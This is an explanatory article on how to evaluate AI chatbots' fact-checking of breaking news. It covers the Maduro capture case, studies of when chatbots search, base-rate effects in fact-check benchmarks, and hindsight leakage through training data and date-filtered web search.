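# Evaluating AI fact-checking during breaking news, before the facts are established

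## What chatbots do when asked about an event still unfolding

People now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok whether startling posts, photos or videos are true, often before journalists or officials have worked out the answer. The replies are harder to judge than quiz answers because an evaluator has to establish what anyone could have known at that moment, and then whether the chatbot's confidence and caution fitted that evidence.

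On January 3, 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the event. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the event and said that such sensational claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events." *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a CJR article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, quotes both replies. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it answered correctly.

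By 8:35 a.m. US Eastern time that Saturday, Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) had reported for the Associated Press that the United States had struck Venezuela and announced Maduro's capture. The AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out the same day, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, that accurate reports existed before Wired asked, and that Claude and Google had not made the mistake.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had no training data from after September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model between the wrong answer on Saturday and the right one on Monday, when ChatGPT searched the web. The Tow Center therefore blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search, and called the failure a product defect. Perplexity's spokesperson gave Wired an explanation consistent with this view,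 saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

The Tow Center's retest shows that old training data cannot be the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence about what went wrong inside ChatGPT. Marcus found the error gone within a couple of hours and supposed that OpenAI had patched it. One question asked twice, two days apart, cannot show whether the answer changed because ChatGPT is erratic in deciding when to search, because OpenAI quietly fixed the problem, or because much more coverage was available by Monday.

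### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text. The model's internal knowledge ends at roughly the date its training stops, called the training cutoff. The published date is approximate because companies provide it as a caution to users and do not guarantee it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes real cutoffs up to a few months later than the stated ones, a gap that spoils the results of the forecasting tests the paper discusses. A model with a September 2024 cutoff has no information about a raid in January 2026, but it was trained on a great deal of text in which Maduro is the sitting president, so one would expect a denial if it answered from memory alone.

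The next step is deciding whether to search. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the model chooses based on the content of the question, though ChatGPT users can also switch search on by hand. Products differ widely in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 real user questions to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Part of the difference comes from the hidden instructions that a company gives its model. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's total.

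The wording of a question can also affect whether a chatbot searches the web. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 questions about facts from two days of news in November 2025, too recent for the models to have learned in training. GPT-5 mini searched for 98% of the questions that contained a time cue, such as a year, "recent" or "today", and for 82% of those without one. For Grok 4 Fast the figures were 99% and 77%, and for Mistral Small 34% and 2%. The researchers chose the cues after seeing the data, and stronger models have since replaced these ones, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. But people who ask about breaking news seldom add the date, and a question like "Has Maduro been captured?" contains no time cue.

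If the model searches, it sends a search engine one or more short queries based on the question. It may then read the results and query again, as OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains. The results depend on the product. In conversations that 613 users donated to Amani and colleagues, ChatGPT received about 14 results per query and DeepSeek about five. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's. Two people who ask different chatbots the same question at the same time may therefore get answers drawn from quite different parts of the web.

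In the last step, synthesis, the model writes a reply from the retrieved pages and its own memory, and it can mix the two within a sentence. Amani and colleagues broke replies into single statements and checked each against the sources. The citation right after a statement supported it in 30–46% of cases. Other cited or retrieved pages supported many of the rest, but at least 15–20% of statements had no support in anything the search returned. These unsupported statements were also the least accurate.

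*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), whose latest tests date from August 2026, found that chatbots failed mostly at finding the evidence. It tested four models on 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who now runs a given company. The models searched for 87.5–93.9% of the questions, with at most two searches each, and the best model answered 71.4% correctly. None of the answers given without a search was right. When a model searched and still got the answer wrong, the cause was usually a badly formed query or a poor or outdated source. Misuse of good evidence explained at most about a sixth of these failures. When Kale gave the same models a summary of the top two Google results, accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. These were fairly easy questions, with answers on well-known pages. Fewer pages cover a story that is an hour old, and some of those will be wrong.

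### How people use Grok to check claims

Journalists asked the Maduro questions as a test, but ordinary users also ask chatbots about breaking news. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, social media users turned to chatbots to verify claims and encountered more falsehoods, according to *Hey chatbot, is this true?*, an AFP report in The Star. This is easiest to see on X, where anyone can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, in a public thread and get a public reply.

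Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025, the first months after X introduced the feature. Four in five requests were replies in an existing thread, so people were mostly reacting to something they had just read. Requests for verification ("Is this true?", "Is this real?") made up 17.8%, compared with 36.6% for general requests for information. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the requests, and its agreement with human readers was fair but imperfect.

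The typical verification request came six hours after the original post, and Grok typically replied in under three minutes. X's Community Notes system is slower. Volunteers write corrections, which appear publicly once contributors who usually disagree rate them helpful. For posts that received a helpful note, the median wait was 21 hours, and in 85.7% of these cases somebody had asked Grok before the note appeared. Only 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about received any note, and contributors rated fewer than one in five of those notes helpful. For many people, Grok's reply was therefore the only check available. Bobek and colleagues did not examine whether the replies were correct.

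### The terms an evaluation needs

A *claim* is a statement, including one about what an image or video shows, that someone can later judge true or false. *Ground truth* is the answer people accept after verification, which evaluators use to score earlier answers. After the raid, a picture spread that showed soldiers in fatigues leading Maduro away. An X user said he had made it with AI, and PolitiFact, a US fact-checking outlet, noted that the agents in authentic images wore no fatigues, so the ground truth for the claim "this photo is genuine" is "false."

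*Verification lag* is the time between a claim's appearance and the moment reliable evidence settles it. PolitiFact published its check on January 5, two days after the images began to spread, but the lag may well have been shorter. For *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, Eurovision News Spotlight's fact-checkers consulted Google's SynthID, a tool that detects some AI-made content, on January 3, the day the images began to spread. The date of a published fact-check gives an upper limit on the lag, and the same caution applies to the 21 hours for Community Notes.

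The *information state* is everything publicly available that bears on a claim at a stated time, whether or not a given chatbot finds it. At 8:35 on the morning of the raid, it included the Associated Press report, but no such report had been available the evening before. ChatGPT's denial was a bad answer because the information state already contradicted it.

*Calibration* is how closely a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often the claims turn out to be true, so a single rumor provides almost no evidence of it. If a chatbot gives each of ten rumors a 70% chance of being true, and about seven are, it is well calibrated on those ten.

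*Restraint* means giving a firm verdict when the evidence supports one and withholding it otherwise. If the only evidence of an explosion is a single video posted five minutes ago, and no one has identified the place, "This cannot be confirmed yet" is a good reply. The same reply about Maduro's capture would have been poor once the Associated Press had reported it, although still much better than a denial.

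### Justified answers and correct answers

The main difficulty in judging a chatbot's answer is that whether it proves right or wrong does not reliably show whether it fit the evidence available at the time. Suppose police name a suspect, two news agencies report the name, and a chatbot repeats it as very likely correct, citing the source. The next day the police withdraw the name. The chatbot was wrong, but it is hard to see what it should have done differently, short of refusing to trust the police and the agencies at all.

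A chatbot that dismisses every startling report as misinformation without looking anything up would have been right on January 3 about the fake photos of Maduro's arrest and wrong about the arrest itself. It would have had equally little reason for either verdict, yet a test made up only of fake photos would give it a perfect score. Something similar happened when Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, showed Gemini 3.1 Pro a miscaptioned video of a market fire. The model was right not to accept the caption, but it wrongly called the footage AI-generated. The video showed a real fire in the United Arab Emirates in 2020.

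### Three kinds of claim

What counts as a good answer depends on how far the evidence has got, and it helps to keep three situations apart.

Some claims have already been reported on, but a chatbot may miss the reports. Maduro's capture was one such claim by the time Wired asked about it. The chatbot may miss a report because only a local outlet has the story, because the search engine has not yet indexed the page, or simply because the chatbot never searched. A firm answer is possible, so a wrong or empty one is a failure of search. The easiest claims in this group are old falsehoods with published rebuttals, and chatbots now handle these fairly well. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia.

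Nobody has yet established whether certain other claims are true. Better searching cannot produce a verdict on these, and the right reply is to say what is known and stop. Full Fact came close to testing this from February 2026, when its reporters began putting questions to chatbots just before publishing their own checks. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, but there is no total from which to calculate an error rate. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all identified a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, then gave the correct answer once the fact-check was online. Grok continued to identify a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real even after the fact-check was published. Some of the items fit this group only loosely, since the original of a recycled video had been online all along.

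OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface, not the consumer product, and had supplied links to posts when the image files themselves would have mattered. Google said that the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. Google's point about old models is fair, but its retest is a weak defense because Gemini could by then find Full Fact's articles.

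Finally, some claims have a true answer that is still changing, such as the death toll after an earthquake. Even the evaluator's answer key goes out of date. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that one of their own questions, about when a stock had reached its highest price in the past year, had a correct answer only on the day the source article appeared. An answer about a changing figure needs to include a time and a source. "At least 12, according to the health ministry at noon" remains true when the toll reaches 30 that evening, unlike "12" alone.

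## Choosing which claims to test

A chatbot that calls every claim false is useless for fact-checking, but it scores 100% on a list of falsehoods and 50% on a list where half the claims are true. The score depends on the *base rate*, the share of claims in the test that are true, which is low when an evaluator takes claims from fact-checking sites.

Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that they already doubt. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) counted the verdicts published from January 2016 to August 2022 by PolitiFact and Snopes, another US fact-checking site. Only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts were True or Mostly True, compared with 29% at Snopes. The table shows how those mixes would affect two imaginary chatbots. For simplicity, it counts every verdict below Mostly True as false.

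| Test set | Share of true claims | Score of a chatbot that calls everything false | Score of a chatbot that is right on 80% of true and 80% of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of falsehoods | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| PolitiFact's mix | 11% | 89% | 80% |
| Snopes's mix | 29% | 71% | 80% |
| Balanced list | 50% | 50% | 80% |

In a test set with PolitiFact's mix of claims, about 11 in every 100 are true. A chatbot that labels every claim false would therefore score about 89%, higher than one that judges 80% of claims correctly. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false claims reveals the difference, since the first chatbot scores 0% on true claims and 100% on false ones, while the second scores 80% on both. But this only works with enough true claims. With only 11, a single mistake changes the score on true claims by about nine percentage points.

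The choice of fact-checker also matters, because switching between Snopes and PolitiFact would change almost all the claims tested while keeping much the same standard of truth. Only 749 of the 11,639 claims that Snopes checked had a match at PolitiFact. Among those matches, Lee and colleagues found just one real contradiction, after allowing for differences in rating scales, focus, wording and timing.

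### Claims that fact-checkers have already debunked

Debunked claims are convenient to test because someone has already found the right answer. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, uses them in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which tests 11 chatbots on ten provably false claims. The company also supplied the material for the NPR test of foreign propaganda that Huo reported in August 2026.

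That test used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral question ("Did this happen?") and a leading one ("Why did this happen?") for each story, and in mid-July they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all 30. One story blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

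On average the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The standard was fairly strict, requiring an answer to open by correcting the claim, analyze the premise or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had published no such report, and only mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Google objected that many "failed" answers still contained useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The first objection is weak in a case like Meta AI's, because a reader who stopped early would have believed the story.

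The more serious limit is that all 15 stories were false. The test included no question like "Why did US forces capture Maduro?", which has the same form as the monastery question but should be answered because its premise is true. The test is also small, so each story accounts for nearly 7% of the result.

The three-quarters figure probably overstates how well the chatbots would handle breaking news. NewsGuard had already published a fact-check of every story, and some of the stories had been circulating for months. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is usually the case in the first hours of a story.

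Including true claims deals with the base rate, but not with the other difficulty, that the answer is already on the web. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings of 6,137 claims from 2007 to 2024, on its six-point scale from True to Pants on Fire. PolitiFact had rated 25% of the claims True or Mostly True, more than double the share that Lee and colleagues found for 2016 to 2022. PolitiFact therefore probably checked more true statements in its early years, although differences in how the two teams collected claims may explain some of the gap.

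Without web search, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's rating on 27% of the claims, while a program that always answered "False" would have matched 31%. To avoid rewarding such a program, DeVerna and colleagues used a measure called macro F1. For each of the six ratings, it combines two shares: how many of the claims the model gave that rating also got it from PolitiFact, and how many of the claims PolitiFact gave that rating also got it from the model. It then averages the six results equally, so doing well on one common rating cannot make up for failing on the other five. On a scale from 0 to 1, the program that always answers "False" scores 0.08 and GPT-4o scores 0.26.

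With web search, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.76. But 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim it was checking, so much of the improvement came from finding the published verdict. In another part of the experiment, the researchers gave models six summaries of PolitiFact articles, each ending with PolitiFact's verdict. The summary for the claim being checked was among the six 98% of the time, and GPT-4o without search reached 0.90. The researchers concluded that access to the right information limits these models more than reasoning does. That seems too strong, because a model could do well by copying the verdict from the summary.

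An hour-old rumor has no published fact-check. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge this "breaking news problem" and expect that models may do worse on new claims. Their test let models answer "Not enough information", but that was never the correct rating because PolitiFact had already settled every claim. The models are also old by now, the newest dating from early 2025.

### Questions written from the day's news

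Some evaluators write new questions from the latest news instead of relying on published fact-checks. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) automatically generates deliberately difficult questions from recent articles, so that models have to search rather than answer from memory. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked chatbots about articles that the BBC had published the same day.

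The researchers ran the test for 14 days, from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 five-option multiple-choice questions per service about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. One question was which city would host the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. The researchers put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search switched on and collected 12,600 answers.

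In a second, smaller test, four of the six chatbots received questions with false details planted in them. The table gives the results of both tests.

| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct on questions with a false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
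| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

Four chatbots impressively scored above 90% on same-day news, but the multiple-choice format helped. With search switched off, models still answered 51–61% of the US & Canada questions correctly, compared with 20% for blind guessing. When the researchers tested the effect of the format on questions from a single day, April 6, accuracy fell from 86.9% with answer options to about 71% without them. The chatbots' ranking stayed the same, and the drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. People who ask about a rumor do not supply five possible answers, so the lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use.

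Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other five services. The chatbots often answered Hindi questions from English pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes a question about Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but one model answered 10% after finding an English industry site that gave 10–12%. Part of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi carried more local stories, which chatbots find harder in any language, and all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have favored English results.

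Three AI models sorted the 1,497 errors into categories and attributed 71.5% of them to retrieval, the step of finding sources. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in 32.7% it had found a related source that gave different details. Another 3.3% came from misreading a correct source.

These results are good evidence of how well chatbots find facts that reporters have already published, but they provide very little evidence of how well chatbots judge claims that nobody has settled. A BBC journalist had established every answer before the chatbot received the question, and the ordinary questions offered no option for "not yet known". The chatbots therefore had to find a report but seldom had to decide whether to believe it. Suzgun and colleagues also took the answer key from the BBC's articles. When one article gave the length of the border between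 India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, they scored the question by that figure, although the standard figure of 4,096 km pointed to a different option.

Whether a chatbot can find news reports is still worth testing, since ChatGPT failed to do so on the morning of Maduro's capture. But a chatbot could score 95% on questions that test this and still label a fake photo as real if no newsroom had examined it.

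The false-premise questions are somewhat closer to how rumors reach a chatbot. Each chatbot got 100 questions covering four days of US & Canada news, and every question contained one altered detail. One question credited a figure about Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, to the Heritage Foundation, when the BBC had credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform. The questions had a sixth answer option, "Insufficient information to answer". The four chatbots scored 19–70% on these questions, compared with 88–96% on ordinary questions from the same service. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

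Claude noticed far more of the false details than Grok did, yet scored much lower, because it often pointed out the problem and then picked an answer anyway instead of abstaining. It is less clear what Grok did well. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that its searches found the true facts even when it missed the false detail, but they also define a correct answer to these questions as one that abstains. They call the results suggestive, which seems right for 100 questions in one language. The BBC had published the correct detail each time, so a chatbot could catch the error by searching, which is not possible with a rumor that no one has checked yet.

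Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked broader questions in a study it published in May 2026. It put 3,136 prompts about politics, the economy, health and other subjects to four chatbots and collected 12,542 answers, according to its *Introducing NewsBench*. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The company's much-quoted figure of 90% for flawed answers about elections also counts political slant and poor sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers had a factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

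Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports an error rate of 44% for breaking-news prompts, compared with 26% for "evergreen" prompts, which do not depend on the latest events. This is some of the most direct evidence that chatbots do worse on fresh stories, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Error rates also varied by subject. Among prompts relevant to voting, the rate was 45% for those on Iran and war powers and 27% for those on the economy, prices and tariffs. If the breaking-news prompts leaned towards war, some of the gap comes from the subject. The measure also treats a date that is off by one day the same as an invented event. Forum AI graded the answers with AI judges, which agreed with its human experts 86% of the time. The judges need current facts too, so they may well make more mistakes on breaking news.

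The Stanford and Forum AI studies ranked chatbots in almost opposite orders, and neither ranking shows which chatbot to trust with a rumor. Grok came second of six on Stanford's BBC questions but last of four in Forum AI's study. OpenAI's chatbot was the weakest of the leading systems in the first and the best by a wide margin in the second. Different model versions could explain some of this, and so could access to the BBC, which Grok cited in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%. The tasks also differed. Picking one detail out of five options rewards a good search, while a long answer about tariffs gives a chatbot many chances to get something wrong.

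### Claims collected before anyone has ruled on them

An evaluator who wants to test judgment on unsettled claims has to collect them before they are settled. Full Fact came close to doing this when its reporters questioned chatbots before publication. They worded each question neutrally, as a reader might, which avoids leading questions. But they asked only about claims that Full Fact had chosen to check, and only when they had nearly finished checking them. In almost all the errors they listed, a chatbot accepted or misidentified something false. In one of the few exceptions, Grok denied a true claim, that the party Reform UK had promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales.

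Public requests to Grok on X would be a better source of claims, since ordinary users choose what to check, typically within hours of the original post. But Bobek and colleagues found that very few of those posts ever receive a Community Note. An evaluator who waited for a published verdict would lose most of the claims, and would lose true claims more often than false ones, because a rumor that proves true is usually reported as news without a fact-check. The evaluator therefore also needs to follow each claim through ordinary reporting, and to state how many were never resolved.

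The evaluator should register each claim before anyone has settled it, recording its exact wording, the time and a copy of any image. The claim should then stay in the test whatever happens. Choosing claims afterwards makes it too easy to remember the spectacular failures and forget the dull claims that a chatbot handled well.

The test also needs claims that may prove true, so evaluators need a selection rule that doesn't depend on whether a claim looks false. For example, an evaluator could decide in advance to register any claim that 50 people ask about within an hour. Early on January 3, that rule could have picked up the report that US forces had captured Maduro and, later, the fake photo of his arrest. A rule of registering posts that look fabricated would have picked up the photo, but it would have picked up the report only if the evaluator mistook it for a fabrication.

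The true and false claims have to come from the same pool and the same stage of the news, before any reliable report has confirmed or refuted them. If true stories from the BBC are added to balance a list of debunked rumors, a chatbot could do well by checking whether a major outlet had covered each story and calling everything else false. If too few claims in the pool turn out to be true, the remedy is to collect for longer.

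Finally, the evaluator should record why they chose each claim and which event it concerns. If 60 claims came from user requests and 40 from an editor's suspicions, readers can then compare the two groups, and discount the second if nearly all its claims are false. The event matters because claims cluster around major news. Lee and colleagues found that fact-checking surged around the start of the pandemic and the 2020 US election, and a live collection would probably surge in the same way. Twenty claims about one raid are much weaker evidence than twenty claims about twenty events, since a single news report may settle most of them, and a chatbot that finds that report will get all of those right.

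## Fixing what could have been known when the model answered

An evaluator can fix what could have been known in two ways. They can ask a chatbot about a claim while it is still unsettled and save everything, or they can wait until the facts are established and then try to reconstruct what information was available at the time. Live questioning is sounder because an answer that nobody has yet cannot leak into the test. Reconstruction is popular because it is quick and repeatable. A researcher can test a new model on a thousand old claims and compare it with last year's models on the same list.

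Most research on rebuilding what could have been known at an earlier date comes from forecasting, where researchers ask models to predict elections, wars and other events whose outcomes are already known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* calls live testing the gold standard but impractical, because outcomes can take months or years to arrive. That objection is much weaker for breaking news, where reliable evidence often settles a claim within days.

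The danger in rebuilding is *hindsight leakage*, the use in a test of information that did not exist when the claim first circulated. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, give the example of the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Facebook removed posts that said the virus was man-made until May 2021, when it allowed them again as the lab-leak theory gained serious attention. A model that judges the claim today might reason from what people knew in 2020 or from what came later, and its score would look the same either way. The model can remember later information if its training text covers the outcome, or it can find that information by searching pages published after the claim.

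### What the model remembers from training

Lu and Setiawan tested a model's memory by hiding the names in claims. They took 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection of claims that fact-checkers have already judged. Each claim contained a name, place, date or similar detail and had a clear verdict of supported or refuted. They asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, whether each claim was true without giving it any evidence, then replaced the names with placeholders and asked again.

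When the names were hidden, the share of true claims that the model recognized as true (its recall) fell from 42% to 13%. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because it also rejected more of the false claims, which made up about 68% of the total. This was no better than the accuracy of a program that always answers "false".

Lu and Setiawan attribute most of the drop to remembered outcomes. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain because hiding names also makes claims harder to understand. For example, the software mistook COVID-19 for a person's name, so "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a claim that an unnamed place had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person, which no fact-checker could confirm.

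To find out whether hiding names affected Qwen by blocking memorised facts or by removing meaning from the claims, they repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before almost all the claims. Its recall of true claims rose from 0.39 to 0.69 when names were hidden, so hiding them does not make every model more likely to answer "false". But GPT-2-XL is a much weaker model. Even with names visible, it was right only 61% of the time, less often than the program that always answers "false", so its results with placeholders are a poor guide to how Qwen would perform without memorised facts. Hiding names also kept Qwen from using some legitimate background knowledge, such as Russia's long record of vaccine research.

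An obvious fix is to tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this on nine models with 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The answers to 201 of the questions came out before every model's training cutoff, and the other 276 came out after. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

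The models did much better on the older questions, even when the researchers told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. That instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups of questions, and 33% for politics and geopolitics, probably the subjects closest to breaking news.

Li and colleagues give good evidence that the newer questions were not simply harder. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, scored 0.136, better than the 0.204 (lower is better) of GPT-5.1, whose training did not. On questions too recent for either model, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead. Reading the models' written explanations would not have exposed the problem, since about 98% of those explanations did not refer to later events.

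It is safest to test a model only on claims that are newer than the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* suggests using the model's release date as the limit, because stated training cutoffs are unreliable. Even this limit can fail, because companies can add recent facts to a model's hidden instructions. Claude's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's training data ended in November 2024.

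### What the model finds by searching

A model whose training ended before an outcome was known may still find that outcome online. To measure this, Lu and Setiawan had to work out when each page in AVeriTeC's evidence first appeared, because the dataset gives only the time when a web archive saved it. They looked for a date in the page's web address and then in its underlying code, which produced a reasonably trustworthy date for 40% of the 5,565 pieces of evidence. For another 40% they had only the archive's date, which shows only that the page existed by then. The rest had no date. They did not check a sample of the dates by hand.

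They then gave Qwen3-14B 2,513 claims with up to five pieces of evidence each and asked for a verdict. In one version of the test, they allowed only evidence dated no later than the claim, and in the other they allowed evidence from any date.

| Claims | Number | Accuracy with claim-time evidence only | Accuracy with later evidence allowed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim-time evidence found | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 9.0 |
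| Some claim-time evidence found | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 3.1 |
| All claims | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 6.3 |

Lu and Setiawan count only the 3.1 points as strictly hindsight, because for those claims the model had evidence in both versions and only the dates differed. They call it an upper limit because their date rule also excluded pages they could not date. The 3.1-point figure applies to fewer than half the claims, so it contributes only about 1.4 points to the 6.3-point gap, not half of it.

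The 9.0-point gap may also include a lot of hindsight. If no evidence existed when someone made a claim, every page the model received in the second version was published after the claim. If evidence existed but had no date, the model lost pages it should have had. Lu and Setiawan cannot tell how many claims fall into each group. Missing dates probably matter a great deal, because only about one in nine pieces of evidence that their rule removed had a trustworthy date after the claim.

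The gap disappeared on QuanTemp++, a collection of claims involving numbers, where allowing later evidence changed accuracy by an insignificant 0.05 points. The two versions of the test were nearly identical, since about 91% of the evidence satisfied the date rule anyway and the model saw the same pages both times for 70% of the claims. The likely reason is that the dataset's creators put a date limit on every search when they collected evidence, so the search engine had already excluded most later pages (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025, *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*).

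This null result therefore shows only that hindsight had little effect in a test with little later evidence, not that hindsight is harmless. Lu and Setiawan may also have missed some leakage. They took most of their dates for QuanTemp++ from web addresses and search results, and they could not tell from either whether a site had updated an old page.

### Why search-engine date limits fail

Google's "before:" operator and DuckDuckGo's date range are meant to return only pages from before a chosen date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested both on about 390 Metaculus questions, using the day each question opened as the cutoff. They collected around 100 pages per question and had a language model score how much each page revealed. At least one page contained major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions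 on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the answer outright for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. The scores are approximate. They matched human readers' scores exactly on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the differences were small.

El Lahib and colleagues identified four ways in which later information got through:

- **Updated pages.** A database of North Korean missile launches, first published in 2017, appeared in a search limited to before November 2021. Its owners had kept adding launches up to 2023.
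- **Related content.** An article from 2016 was itself unchanged, but the list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** One page gave 2020 as its last update, yet its text mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Telling omissions.** A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran from 1951 to 2025 and listed no war, which strongly suggests the answer to a question about whether one would start by 2024.

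News sites are especially prone to the first two problems, because they rewrite stories at the same web address and surround old articles with new headlines.

To see how much the leaks helped, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. With only the pages that contained major leaks, the score fell to 0.108 (given as 0.10 in the paper's abstract). This is good evidence that leaks can make a poor forecaster look skilled, but it does not measure how much they improve scores in a typical test, because the researchers chose questions for which Google had returned the answer and showed the model the leaked pages without the dozens of clean ones that would normally come with them.

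Rebuilding soon after an event reduces the problem but does not remove it. About 46% of Google's pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

Even a page with the right date and no updates can reveal what happened later, because a present-day search engine selected it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "jan 6", limited to before 2020, that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College. Nobody would have connected that date with the topic before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Questions can also reveal the outcome when researchers write them after the event. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask unless it had happened. Registering a claim's exact wording while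 it is circulating prevents this.

### What the remedies cost

A researcher can keep pages from changing by saving them once in a frozen archive, then giving the model only those from before a chosen date. *FutureSim* (2026), a forecasting test, uses 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources and blocks access to the live web. Such tests are less realistic because, as *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, models cannot search the open web and have fewer tools. An archive for breaking news would also need the posts, videos and official statements that circulate before any newspaper has a story.

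An evaluator who did not save those pages may not find copies elsewhere. The usual fallback is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages. *The Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet after a “breakdown” in archiving projects* (Deck and Tameez, 2025) examined the archive's coverage of 100 major news sites. According to Gizmodo's summary, it found 1.2 million homepage snapshots from January 1 to May 15, 2025, but only 148,628 from May 17 to October 1. On average, snapshots of each site went from one every 16 minutes to one about every two hours, which is too sparse to show what a site was reporting in the first hour of a story. The breakdown may have been temporary, but the Internet Archive says that some publishers now block the Wayback Machine because they fear AI companies will copy their articles from it.

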